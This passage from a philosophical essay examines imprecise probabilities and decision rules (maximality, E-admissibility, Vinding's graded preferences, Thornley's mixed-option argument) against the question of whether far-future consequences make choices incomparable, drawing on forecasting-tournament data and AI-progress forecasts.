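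Friedman and colleagues tested this by checking whether vaguer versions of the forecasts were less accurate. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. With seven bins, about as many as the agencies' standard phrases distinguish, a forecast of 75% becomes 78.6%. Three bins correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and two bins to saying only that something is likely or unlikely. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

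| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Score worsens with 7 bins | With 3 bins | With 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the best 2% of participants each year. Questions on which their scores were already close to zero probably inflate their average loss, but their median loss was still 10.2% with seven bins. For people without training, an exact percentage carried hardly more information than a seven-step scale, but replacing the best forecasters' figures with a wide range would have lost information.

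DiGiovanni accepts that intuition can be surprisingly precise in familiar fields. But on average, participants made these forecasts only 76 days before the question closed, and his argument works with much less imprecision than the tournament could detect. If events of a certain kind happen 40% of the time, a forecaster who says 41% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0001, the square of her error. On any one question, luck changes the gap between her score and that of someone who says 40% by about a hundred times as much, so it would take roughly 38,000 independent questions to tell the two apart reliably. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that AI safety spending would change the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and detecting an error of that size would take about 38 billion questions.

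Small uncertainties also accumulate when a person multiplies several estimates together. Suppose she estimates the good a policy does at 10 units by multiplying five factors, each known to within 20%. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 to 24.9. If she estimates the harm at 5 units in the same way, it could be anywhere from 1.6 to 12.4. When the two sets of factors vary independently, the net effect ranges from about −9 to 23, even though she knows every factor fairly well and estimates twice as much good as harm.

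DiGiovanni points out that superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differ by several orders of magnitude even after extensive debate, which is hard to explain if their intuitions reliably account for everything important. But such disagreement doesn't automatically make policies incomparable. Someone whose estimates of the risk run from 0.01% to 10% should still want a measure that halves it and does nothing else. If the measure also has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, its effect ranges from adding almost one percentage point of risk to removing four, and she can no longer say whether it helps.

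Recent forecasts of AI progress could be checked quickly. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, yet in August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

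Some forecasts have been accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output so far. Epoch AI, a research group, found that median forecasts for several AI tests in 2025 were close to the actual results. The median for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

The errors in Todd's review mostly went in one direction, which is what matters most for DiGiovanni's argument. Averaging forecasts removes much of the random error, but it can't remove a bias that the forecasters share. A typical forecaster asked in 2025 whether AI would pass 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 would have guessed no, and a coin toss would have had a better chance of being right. Feedback helped Todd find two mistakes in his method by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate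 afterwards, but nobody can use feedback like this to correct a forecast of the far future.

AI systems have made good short-range forecasts much cheaper. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. It adds that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question, such as conditional ones, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. Comparing two policies takes a conditional forecast for each, but only one of these forecasts can be tested, because only one policy goes ahead. A forecaster with an excellent record on wars may therefore have no record on the question a policymaker needs answered.

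### A line with no obvious place

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that small everyday decisions involve the same kind of unawareness as decisions about the cosmos, yet people make them without difficulty. Dickens describes a scale from dice rolls through geopolitics to the far future, and sees no justification for drawing a line just past geopolitics. He argues that DiGiovanni's doubt about superforecasters would also apply to forecasts for next year, since they have no direct record of forecasting 2027 either.

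The parallel with 2027 is weaker than it looks, because forecasters have predicted many years that were each new in some way, and 2027 is another such year. Dickens is right that there is no natural cutoff between the predictable and the unpredictable, but DiGiovanni doesn't claim that there is one. He holds that unawareness is a matter of degree, and the point at which a choice becomes arbitrary differs for each pair of options, as in the example of the price of a ticket on the end of a war.

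In a short story, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler asks where choices become arbitrary. The passengers want to get off as late as they can before the border of a country whose people hold preferences about the total good that are no better justified than the opposite ones. At the first station, they choose whether to press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity, and they assume that extinction would be bad. Further along, they can stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone, then stop a group of bioengineers from releasing a deadly pandemic, then prevent an American nuclear strike on Russia. Much later, they can try to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which may be the first of these choices that anyone really faces. A passenger named Tony always gets off well before that station, but can't say exactly where the border is.

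One reader objected that the early choices are easy only because Buhler describes them by their results. If the label on the extinction button might be false, the choice is no longer clear. Buhler answered with the case of the hostile AI, whose success is likely but not guaranteed. He notes that even then, a humanity that survives an attack might be better prepared for the next. He compares this to how putting out every small fire can make a forest more vulnerable to a large one.

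We can use this complication to locate the border. Suppose an attack would end humanity with probability q. Without an attack, there is a 20% risk that something else ends humanity later. People who survive an attack might lower that risk to as little as 10%, or not at all. Preventing the attack therefore gives humanity an 80% chance of survival, while letting it happen gives at most 90% × (1 − q). If we count only humanity's survival and ignore the victims of a failed attack, prevention is better on every estimate when q is more than 1 in 9, and incomparable with standing by when q is less. The border lies between two stations, even though each station differs only slightly from the one before. In practice it would be blurred, because the 10% is itself a rough figure.

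Buhler's point counts against the empirical premise, which says that no two actions people can actually take fall on the near side. One realistic pair there would refute the premise, but Buhler doesn't offer one. The choices near the end of the line are also hard for reasons the formula leaves out. For instance, a rival might see an American campaign against nuclear weapons as a threat, and the campaign might draw attention away from AI.

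### Two nearly identical weights

Grilo argues that an arbitrary guess doesn't show that two things are incomparable. Someone holding two objects of about 1 kg whose masses differ by a millionth of a kilogram can only make an arbitrary guess about which is heavier. A good laboratory balance, however, can detect a difference a hundred times smaller. Nobody could have measured the difference 10,000 years ago, but Grilo thinks the expected masses were comparable even then. He sees arbitrary comparisons as a reason to do more research, and he expects research to remove most of the uncertainty about how to do good.

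DiGiovanni agrees that the masses are comparable. But an expected mass depends on a person's evidence, and this person has no scale. Getting better evidence later would not tell her which object to call heavier now.

A better reply for Grilo is that she should treat the expected masses as equal. The objects look and feel the same, so she has no reason to favour either. The small-improvement test confirms this, because if someone visibly sticks a one-gram weight to the left-hand object, she should expect that one to be heavier. Suppose instead that she has to compare a sealed crate she has seen only in a photograph with a sack she has only heard described. If someone added a gram to the crate, she still couldn't tell which was heavier. The nearly identical weights are a case of balanced evidence, like the fair coin, and they don't show that evidence about charities or AI policy is balanced.

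Dickens gives an example that looks closer to those cases. Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks which weighs more. She is right-handed, which might favour the right pile, but she reads from left to right, which might favour the left. Dickens would treat the piles as having equal expected weight. If Alice then shows him a pebble from the left pile, he is inclined to think the rest of that pile is heavier than the right one, because an object drawn at random from all of them is more likely to come from the larger pile.

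That makes the pebble strong evidence rather than a small improvement. If one pile has twice as many objects as the other, a random draw comes from it two times in three. One commenter proposed a fairer test, in which a light wind blows a little dust from one pile onto the other. Someone who now bets on the pile that gained dust must have thought the piles were exactly balanced before. Dickens would presumably accept this, since he says he can't imagine finding two cases to be neither equally nor unequally plausible. His disagreement with DiGiovanni is therefore partly about whether that state of mind exists, which also divided Keynes from the defenders of Comparability.

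### Beating chance

The researcher Gregory Lewis, who defends exact forecasts, notes that even snap judgments about geopolitics comfortably beat chance, whether they come from superforecasters or people with little training. If a person's best guess about a policy is right slightly more often than it is wrong, following it seems better than ignoring it.

DiGiovanni replies that an imprecise forecast is not a random one. Someone whose range is 45% to 65% can still name a best guess if pressed. He also questions whether hunches about total consequences beat chance, since they may reflect things other than the truth.

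Suppose a person has a hunch that A is better than B, and that acting on it gains 1 unit if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the chance that it is right lies between 51% and 60%, acting on the hunch gains between 0.02 and 0.2 units on average, so acting on it dominates ignoring it. If the chance lies between 45% and 60%, the average gain ranges from −0.1 to 0.2, and the two options are incomparable. So Lewis is right that a slight edge is enough, provided that the whole range lies above 50%. For war forecasts, a good track record can show that it does. Without such a record, a person has to argue that her biases are too weak to cancel whatever insight she has.

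Dickens proposes to settle the matter by proof. His model uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, in which patterns called spaceships travel across the grid. Horizontal spaceships count as good and vertical ones as bad, and a person sees only one small square of a huge grid. If the hidden cells are random, he expects that someone could prove that this person can predict better than chance whether the whole grid is good or bad on balance.

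He is probably right, but his claim depends heavily on the word "random". Suppose the visible part is ahead by 1 unit and there are 10,000 hidden effects, each a gain or a loss of 1 decided by a fair coin. The total then favours the visible side with a probability of about 50.4%, which is better than chance. But if the coin lands on the good side 49.995% of the time, the hidden effects add up to −1 on average and the advantage is gone. The person therefore needs to know that the hidden effects are balanced to within 1 part in 20,000, and DiGiovanni says she lacks this kind of knowledge.

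### Betting that the comparison is sound

Someone who finds this convincing still can't be certain of it. Her intuitions may be much better calibrated than DiGiovanni believes. If they are worthless, nothing she does is better than anything else on impartial grounds, so she may seem to lose nothing by acting as if they are good.

This would work if she were indifferent whenever her intuitions fail her. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her judgment is sound and a project is worth 1 unit, and that otherwise it is worth 0. The project's expected value is then 0.1, and she should support it. But DiGiovanni claims that when her judgment is unsound, the project's expected value is a range, say from −5 to 5. The overall expected value then ranges from −4.4 to 4.6, which still includes zero. With these figures, she would have to be more than 5/6 confident that her judgment is sound to support the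 project.

A different wager concerns theories of rationality. Someone might think DiGiovanni's approach is probably right but give some credence to the traditional Bayesian view. Since only the Bayesian view gives her impartial grounds for choosing, and the stakes under it are enormous, perhaps she should follow it. DiGiovanni takes this wager more seriously, because the Bayesian's reasons aren't just another consideration to weigh within the imprecise view. His main reply is that comparing stakes across theories requires a common scale, and it's unclear why a vast expected benefit under one theory should outweigh, for example, a duty to one's family under another. He says he isn't very confident in this reply.

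The wager also doesn't settle which credences a person should have, because the Bayesian view requires exact credences without specifying which ones. Two Bayesians with the same evidence may have equally coherent credences that favour the AI safety project in one case and count against it in the other. A person who bets on the Bayesian view must still choose between these sets of credences, and her evidence helps her no more with that choice than it did before.

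## One dissenting estimate against all the rest

Under maximality, one probability function can block a preference that every other function in the representor supports. Magnus Vinding built an essay around this feature. In one case, a group of sentient beings is about to be tortured for life, and a bystander can either do nothing, which prevents none of it, or do A. Depending on the function, A's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Because A is very slightly worse than doing nothing on one function, maximality permits her to do nothing, and a rule that picks the option with the best worst case requires it.

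The urn is a milder case. A sure 40.01 is worth 0.01 more than the red bet if 40% of the balls are red, and 29.99 less if 70% are. Under maximality the two are incomparable, though few people would hesitate to take the bet.

Some theorists require a representor to contain every weighted average of its members, so that no function is alone in how it ranks two options. This hardly helps, because if A is behind by 0.001 on one function and ahead by 1,000 on another, an average of the two puts A behind only if the first function gets more than 99.9999% of the weight.

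Defenders of maximality can reply that the bystander has other reasons to act. As a commenter on the essay remarked, nobody needs a theory of the impartial good to know not to kick puppies. But Vinding's claim is about impartial reasons. He accepts that A is better if it dominates, but he denies that the bystander has no overall impartial reason to favour A whenever it falls short of dominating. He also points out that maximality by itself determines only which options she may choose.

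### A verdict that disappears

Suppose A's expected value runs from 0.1 to 100 and B's from 0 to 0.05. A's lowest value is above B's highest, so A dominates. A little new evidence then moves the bottom of A's range to −0.05. B is now better on the credence function that gives this value, so the options are incomparable, although the top of A's range is still 2,000 times the top of B's.

Most evidence has no such effect. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes someone who can't say whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. This person gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a pause. If the number rises to 40,000, every function in their representor moves slightly in favour of the pause, but pausing and not pausing stay incomparable. DiGiovanni thinks this is the right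 response to a small improvement in the evidence. Vinding objects that 6,000 signatures can make no difference while, at some later point, a single extra one settles the matter.

Any rule that picks an option has a point at which its choice changes. Someone who values the red bet at exactly 55 prefers it to a sure 54.99 and prefers a sure 55.01 to it. A mistake near that point loses her only about 0.01 by her own estimate. In Vinding's example, by contrast, maximality stops requiring A and permits B when B is better by at most 0.1 on one function and worse by almost 100 on another.

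Vinding concludes that maximality goes wrong somewhere in practice but leaves open where. One possibility is that it gives no verdict even on everyday choices. DiGiovanni says that no plausible function makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the pavement. Vinding answers that the world might be a computer simulation, or might work in ways physics hasn't discovered, and that these possibilities could supply a dissenting function. This is the weaker half of his argument, because such a function would have to favour the road in particular, by enough to outweigh everything people know about cars, and no evidence supports that.

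The other possibility is that maximality handles small choices well but stops ranking the options as someone counts more of the consequences. The action from the discussion of forecasting does 10 units of good now and has effects between −1 and 1 in each later year. It is better than doing nothing if nine later years count and incomparable with doing nothing if eleven do, although the two extra years change very little about the action.

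DiGiovanni already accepts that there is no natural point at which a comparison becomes arbitrary. Clifton suggested in a comment that "better" might be vague, so that the verdict doesn't stop holding in any particular year, but he conceded that a person would still have to draw a line somewhere to decide.

### Edges that nobody can place

The objection gets worse if the representor has no exact boundary. DiGiovanni supposes that the person's credence that a pause would reduce the risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and asks why it shouldn't run from 0.42 to 0.66, or from 0.5 to 0.7. If a harmful pause is as bad as a helpful one is good, the first two ranges make the pause incomparable with carrying on. On the third, the pause is better everywhere except at 0.5, where the two options are equal, so it dominates under the looser definition. If she sets the edges arbitrarily, that choice may therefore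 determine the verdict. If she leaves them vague, it is unclear whether she has a preference.

DiGiovanni replies, as he does about averages, that rough edges are unavoidable, while an exact figure adds a further arbitrary choice. A person's principles, such as fitting the evidence, favouring simpler hypotheses and deferring to people who know more, don't support a credence as exact as 0.55 in the pause case.

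This argument defends ranges well as descriptions of belief, but it defends maximality less well. When an edge of the range lies close to the point where the verdict changes, the unavoidable arbitrariness in placing that edge can decide what a person may do.

Replacing ranges with degrees doesn't remove sharp boundaries either. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, considers the proposition that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. No exact credence seems right, and neither does any exact upper limit, such as 0.0001 or 0.00009. The same problem arises with "tall". Some philosophers add a category of borderline cases, but then need a sharp line where that category begins. Others give "tall" degrees of truth, but then need a sharp line where the degree first drops below 1.

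Rinard's own solution is to treat an interval as only ruling out the numbers outside it as the person's credence, with no implication about those inside. Several intervals can then describe the same person accurately, some more specifically than others. This affects maximality. If A is better throughout an accurate interval, she prefers A. But if A is better in one part and worse in another, she can't conclude that the options are incomparable, because a narrower interval might also be accurate, and A might be better throughout it. So someone who chooses a wide interval to be safe can't infer from it that she has no preference.

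Another entrant in the competition proposed trimming the representor so that a small set of functions at its edge can't block a preference. One doubtful function then can't block a near-unanimous verdict, but trimming creates a new edge where the verdict can still change abruptly. The entrant admits that nobody has a principled way to decide how much to trim, and that many options affecting the far future would remain incomparable because functions in the middle of the representor disagree about them.

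### Preferring by degrees

Vinding would let preferences come in degrees, from 1 for a full preference for A to −1 for a full preference for B. If A dominates, the degree is 1. If neither option dominates, his illustrative formula is:

degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B)

Suppose A's value ranges from −1 to 100 and B's from −100 to 1. The midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5, and each half-width is 50.5, so the degree of preference is 99 ÷ 101, or about 0.98, while maximality gives no preference. In the example where A's lowest value dropped to −0.05, the degree falls only from 1 to 0.998. In the torture case, it is just under 1.

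Small improvements now make a difference as well. Raising the sure amount from 50 to 51 lowers the degree of preference for the red bet from 0.33 to 0.27. When the alternative is to do nothing, the degree of preference for A is the share of A's range above zero minus the share below. For the action that does 10 units of good now, the degree declines gradually as she counts more years.

| Later years counted | Range of the total | Maximality | Degree |
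|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 to 19 | act | 1 |
| 11 | −1 to 21 | incomparable | 0.91 |
| 20 | −10 to 30 | incomparable | 0.50 |
| 100 | −90 to 110 | incomparable | 0.10 |

Vinding compares the two options directly because ranking each by its degree of preference over doing nothing would give absurd results. A gain of between 1 and 2 cents would score 1 and beat a gamble between losing a cent and winning a billion dollars. He defends the midpoint on the grounds that any other point leans towards optimism or pessimism, that it minimises the largest possible error, and that it gives transitive rankings. He doesn't insist on the formula and thinks someone may find a better graded rule. In practice, he would spend in proportion to the degree of preference, mostly on research that improves the estimates and on building up money and people that later altruists can redirect.

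The table depends on the later effects being centred exactly on zero. If each year's effect ran from −1.1 to 0.9, the total after 100 years would run from −100 to 100, and the degree would be 0. Counting more years would make it negative. DiGiovanni raised this kind of doubt in a comment, saying that when he weighs the total consequences of two actions, he sees no reason to think that either end of the range is further from zero than the other. Vinding answers that the arguments for research and flexible resources are stronger than those against them, and that research also helps people act on considerations they have yet to discover. DiGiovanni doubts this, because such projects could still have large unintended effects on which future gets locked in.

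### Where the formula fails

Vinding mainly objects that maximality gives too much power to a single dissenting estimate, but his own formula can give that estimate more. Suppose every function but one gives A a value between 1 and 2, and the last gives it −1,000. Under maximality, A is incomparable with doing nothing. The formula divides the midpoint of the range, −499, by its half-width, 501, to get −0.996, which is almost a full preference for doing nothing. Vinding notes that an improved formula could distinguish one weak dissenting estimate from widespread dissent, but it would need information that the representor doesn't contain.

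Elga first objected that the midpoint rule makes people bet as if they had exact credences. He later withdrew this objection because the philosopher Sarah Moss had found a follower of the rule whose bets match no exact credences, and he concluded that the rule was "in even worse shape" than he had thought. Walley's example of a football fan shows how this can happen. If she separately values three tickets, one paying 100 on a win, one on a draw and one on a loss, the midpoints of her ranges are 41.67, 37.50 and 16.67. They add up to 95.83, although the three tickets together are certain to pay 100. The problem does not show up in the urn example because only one quantity is uncertain there, so the midpoint of every bet is its value when 55% of the balls are red.

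When there is more than one uncertain quantity, adding the same thing to both options can also reverse how the midpoint rule ranks them. Vinding himself gave this example in a reply to Clifton. Each row gives expected values under four probability functions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
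| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The formula gives a preference of degree 0.5 for A over B. After the addition, it gives a preference of degree 0.5 for B over A. Yet A is ahead by 1 on functions 1 and 4 and behind by 1 on functions 2 and 3, both before and after the addition. The formula therefore violates what decision theorists call *independence*, the requirement that a shared addition not change how two options rank. Aldred and Tremlett quote Clifton's judgement that violating it is "pretty bad" in a rule that is supposed to track which option is better.

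Vinding replies that the reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking. He also suggests that a shared background may properly matter before the outcome is known, since it changes the total a person should expect under each option. That is hard to accept when the choice can't affect the background, such as how happily people lived in some ancient civilisation. A person who cares about everyone's welfare would then have to form a view about the distant past before she could rank two charities.

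Even when a large background doesn't reverse a preference, it lowers the degree the formula gives. Suppose we take the options with a degree of 0.98 and add a background that could be worth anything from −10,000 to 10,000, whichever function is right about A and B. The midpoints are still 99 apart, but the half-widths now sum to 20,101, so the degree drops to 0.005. Someone who tries to take everything into account will find that almost all her preferences are very weak.

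Clifton would instead compare options by the midpoint of their difference, computed function by function so that the background cancels. In the four-function example, this gives a tie both before and after the addition. But he notes that the rule can produce cycles. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1, 0; 0, 2, 1; and 1, 0, 2 on three functions. The first is ahead of the second by 2 on one function and behind by 1 on the other two, so the midpoint of the difference is 0.5 in its favour. The second beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first. Clifton isn't sure that a graded preference has to be free of cycles. Gustafsson's example of the job candidate who paid $60 to get his original contract back suggests that a preference should be free of cycles if people are going to act on it.

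### Do the functions carry weight?

The judges had a more basic doubt. Mogensen pointed out that under maximality, one option either should be preferred to another or should not, and he was unsure what a preference of degree 0.9 would mean. Vinding partly answers this by tying the degree to how much a person should stake on an option and how urgently she should look for more information. Clifton's main worry was that the edges of the representor are "hopelessly fuzzy", so that in practice nobody could tell whether the degree is positive. Vinding expects the range of cases without a verdict to be much narrower than under maximality, particularly if a person compares the strategy that looks best with the one that looks worst.

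A commenter rejected the idea of an outlier. On this view, each function is in the representor because it is one admissible way of turning the same limited evidence into exact probabilities, and no function has more authority than another. The representor also doesn't determine what share of it any group of functions makes up, so "all the rest" are not a majority. If one function were less plausible than another, the person should drop it from the representor.

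Vinding replies that people can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if they could make only that one distinction. The vague boundary between the two also suggests to him that plausibility falls off gradually. This is reasonable, but it supports giving the functions different weights, which his formula does not do. Elga describes an older theory of this kind, by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, which assigns each function a reliability score and applies worst-case choice to those that are reliable enough. A dissenting function with a low score can then no longer block a verdict, but the verdict can still jump at the cut-off for "reliable enough".

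Another entrant complained that maximality uses only the extremes, treating a credence of 0.45 to 0.65 as if it were just those two numbers and so ignoring the range's lean towards the pause. For a choice between two options, that is accurate. The lean does affect what further evidence would do. Evidence about 1.2 times as likely if the pause helps as if it backfires would bring the lowest credence function up to even odds, while bringing the highest one down to even odds would take evidence about 1.9 times as likely if the pause backfires as if it helps. Vinding's formula reflects the lean without further evidence, as a preference for the pause to degree 0.5, but it also uses only the ends of the range.

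### How extreme a dissenter can be

Sometimes the dissenting function should never have been in the representor. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against the view that a person with no evidence should have a credence spread from 0 to 1, as Joyce holds for the coin that nobody has tossed. In the paper's example, a person knows that one urn holds only green marbles and knows nothing about the colours in a second, the mystery urn. She should be more confident of drawing green from the first, so no function in her representor may give green a probability of 1 for the mystery urn. Excluding only the endpoints isn't enough, because she should also be more confident of drawing green from a third urn, which holds a million marbles, all green except one. That excludes every value from 0.999999 up for the mystery urn.

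These functions behave like the one in the torture case. Suppose she can have either a ticket that pays $10,000 if the third urn yields green or a ticket that pays the same if the mystery urn does. The first is worth $9,999.99 on every function. If her credence that the mystery urn will yield green covers everything between 0 and 1, the second ticket is worth more on a few functions, by less than a cent, so the tickets are incomparable under maximality. Rinard's argument removes those functions without changing the rule.

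A defender of maximality could treat the torture case similarly and deny that anyone's evidence supports the function on which A adds a nanosecond. DiGiovanni warns that choosing credences to reach the moral verdict one wants is motivated reasoning. Rinard avoids this because she starts from a judgement about confidence that the person already has before being offered a ticket.

She also argues that a credence spread from 0 to 1 prevents learning. Suppose that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are. Each green marble drawn and put back multiplies the odds on "all green" by ten. But functions that start at 0 or 1 stay there, so the range is still 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles. Excluding the endpoints doesn't change this, because for any final probability some function started low enough to end up there. If the range starts at 0.00001 instead, five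 green marbles take its lowest function just above one half, and ten take it to about 0.99999. So if evidence is available, it can overcome a dissenting function that isn't too extreme.

Clifton defends extreme imprecision in one imaginary case. A reader of the bracketing paper had asked whether a set of functions that disagree completely would really leave him undecided about a bet that wins $1 or loses $10 billion. Clifton answered that real credences should rarely be so imprecise, but he imagined a demon who announces that "the F of every X is between 0 and 1" and asks how likely it is that the next F will be below one half. Since Clifton has no idea what F or X means, he thinks a credence from 0 to 1 is sensible here, and that even a bet paying $10 billion if F is below one half may be incomparable with refusing it.

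His reason is that he has no basis for choosing which quantity to spread his credence over. In the appendix to *Should you go with your best guess?*, most of which he wrote, he illustrates this with van Fraassen's factory, which makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1. If someone spreads her credence evenly over the length of the side, the probability that the side is shorter than 1/2 is 1/2. If she spreads it evenly over the area of a face, the probability is 1/4. For F, an even spread over the kth power gives a probability of 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>. If the demon's bet costs $1 when it loses, it has a positive expected value unless k is at least 34. So the dissenter thinks it natural to spread credence evenly over the 34th power of an unknown quantity.

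Another commenter noticed that anything a person can say about F, she can also say about 1 minus F. If she has no idea what F is, she should treat the two alike, and then F is as likely to be below one half as above it. This is a strong reply unless she suspects that the demon chose F to make her lose, but then she isn't ignorant about the bet. Clifton acknowledged that he had picked a demon because it gave a reason for suspicion, and that he couldn't think of a real process that would justify such extreme imprecision. He also argued that an exact credence has a similar problem, since it would commit him to refusing other bets that look excellent on equally arbitrary ways of spreading credence. But cluelessness about charities requires far less imprecision, since DiGiovanni's range for the pause, 0.45 to 0.65, already leaves a person without a preference.

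## One life for sure or a bet on a hundred

Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices when there are only two options, but they can permit different choices when there is a third. In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) imagines someone who knows so little about a proposition X that some functions in her representor put its probability below 0.01 and others put it above 0.99. One of her options saves 100 people if X is true, another saves 100 people if X is false, and the third saves one person for sure.

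### Best on no function

If the probability of X is p, the bet on X saves 100p people on average and the bet against X saves 100(1 − p).

| Option | p = 0.005 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if not X | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sure life beats the bet on X when p is below 0.01, and it beats the bet against X when p is above 0.99. So neither bet dominates it, and under maximality she may save the one person. Worst-case choice requires her to, because each bet's lowest expected value is below 1. But on every function in the representor, one of the bets is worth at least 50, so the sure life is at least 49 behind the best option. It is *nowhere best*, meaning that it doesn't have the highest expected value on any function in the representor, so E-admissibility forbids it.

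The two rules can disagree without such an extreme range. In the urn case, between 40% and 70% of the balls are red. Suppose the choice is between the red bet, the black bet and a sure 45. The red bet is worth only 40 on one function and the black bet only 30 on another, so neither dominates the 45. Yet on every function, at least one of the bets is worth 50 or more. The rules disagree about any sure amount between 40 and 50. If the urn held between 49.5% and 50.5% red, they would disagree only about amounts between 49.5 and 50.

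Levi used a similar case to defend E-admissibility. One gamble wins 55 if a hypothesis is true and loses 45 if it is false, another gamble does the reverse, and the third option is to refuse both. The two gambles' expected values always add up to 10, so one of them is worth at least 5 and refusing is never best. Levi then changes the stakes to a win of 45 and a loss of 55, which makes refusing best whenever the probability of the hypothesis is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore permits refusing only at the second stakes. Maximality permits it at both, because it compares options two at a time, and each gamble is better than refusing on some probability functions and worse on others. Levi objects that maximality ignores how much better or worse each option is.

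Bradley prefers maximality partly because E-admissibility can rule out an option that it permits against each alternative alone. A diner who would accept steak if the only alternative were fish, and also if the only alternative were chicken, should presumably accept steak when all three are available. But E-admissibility permits the sure life if the only alternative is the bet on X, and also if the only alternative is the bet against X, but not if both bets are on offer.

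The principle is less compelling here than in the dinner example. Choosing the sure life over the bet on X is permissible only because some credence functions make X very improbable, and on those functions the bet against X is worth almost 100 lives. When both bets are available, no function ranks the sure life best. Levi thinks such reversals result from incomparability and are not a sign of irrationality.

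### Forbidding without preferring

Thornley first uses the case against DiGiovanni's normative premise, that a person is justified in preferring an option only if she can expect her idealised self to favour it. If some function in her representor ranks the sure life above the bet on X, her idealised self might settle on that function, so she can't expect her idealised self to favour the bet. The same is true of the bet against X, so the premise implies that she isn't justified in preferring either bet to the sure life. But Thornley thinks that if only the consequences matter, it is plainly wrong to save just one person. He concludes that she must be justified in preferring at least one of the bets, since nothing else could make saving just one person wrong.

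Most people will share DiGiovanni's view that the choice is wrong, but the last step of his argument doesn't follow. Levi forbids refusing both gambles in his own example, yet he says that refusing is not inferior to either gamble and that all three options are noncomparable in expected value. On Levi's account, a person chooses wrongly if she takes an option that no admissible function recommends, whether or not she prefers a particular alternative. DiGiovanni could therefore keep his premise about preferences and adopt E-admissibility as a separate rule about choices.

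### Tossing a coin

Thornley's second argument starts from maximality and doesn't rely on anyone's sense of what is wrong. Suppose the chooser plans to flip a fair coin and bet on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. The expected number of lives saved is ½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p), which is 50 whatever p is. This plan dominates the sure life, so if she has a coin, maximality also forbids her to save only one person.

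Howard Raiffa made the same point in 1961 in response to Ellsberg. Many people would rather bet on a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of the two, whichever colour they have to bet on. Raiffa suggested drawing a ball from the unknown urn without looking at it and tossing a coin to decide which colour to call. The chance of a match is then one half, the same as the chance of winning a bet on the known urn.

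To turn this example into an argument against DiGiovanni, Thornley needs two assumptions, and he quotes passages suggesting that DiGiovanni accepts both. The first is that if one option dominates another, a person can expect her idealised self to value the dominant option more highly, and the second is that this expectation is enough to justify preferring it. She is then justified in preferring the coin toss to the sure life on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is ever justified in such a preference, so his conclusion is false if people face choices like this one. His empirical premise is that any two actions people can take are incomparable. If "actions" includes acting on a coin toss, the example threatens that premise. Otherwise, it shows that his conclusion doesn't follow from his premises.

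### Pearce's result

The coin toss is a mixture, or mixed option, which is a commitment to let a lottery decide what to do. If an option is nowhere best, some mixture of the available options dominates it. For this result, Thornley cites a lemma that the game theorist David Pearce published in 1984. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, notes that the statistician Abraham Wald had already found a related theorem in the 1940s.

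Pearce proved the lemma by treating the problem as a game. One player picks a mixture and tries to get as far ahead of some option N as possible. Her opponent picks a probability function and tries to keep her lead small. If N is not best under any probability function, she can get ahead of it whenever she knows which function her opponent has picked. By a well-known theorem about such games, a player who can randomise loses nothing by moving first. So she also has a mixture that is ahead of N whichever function her opponent picks afterwards, and that mixture dominates N.

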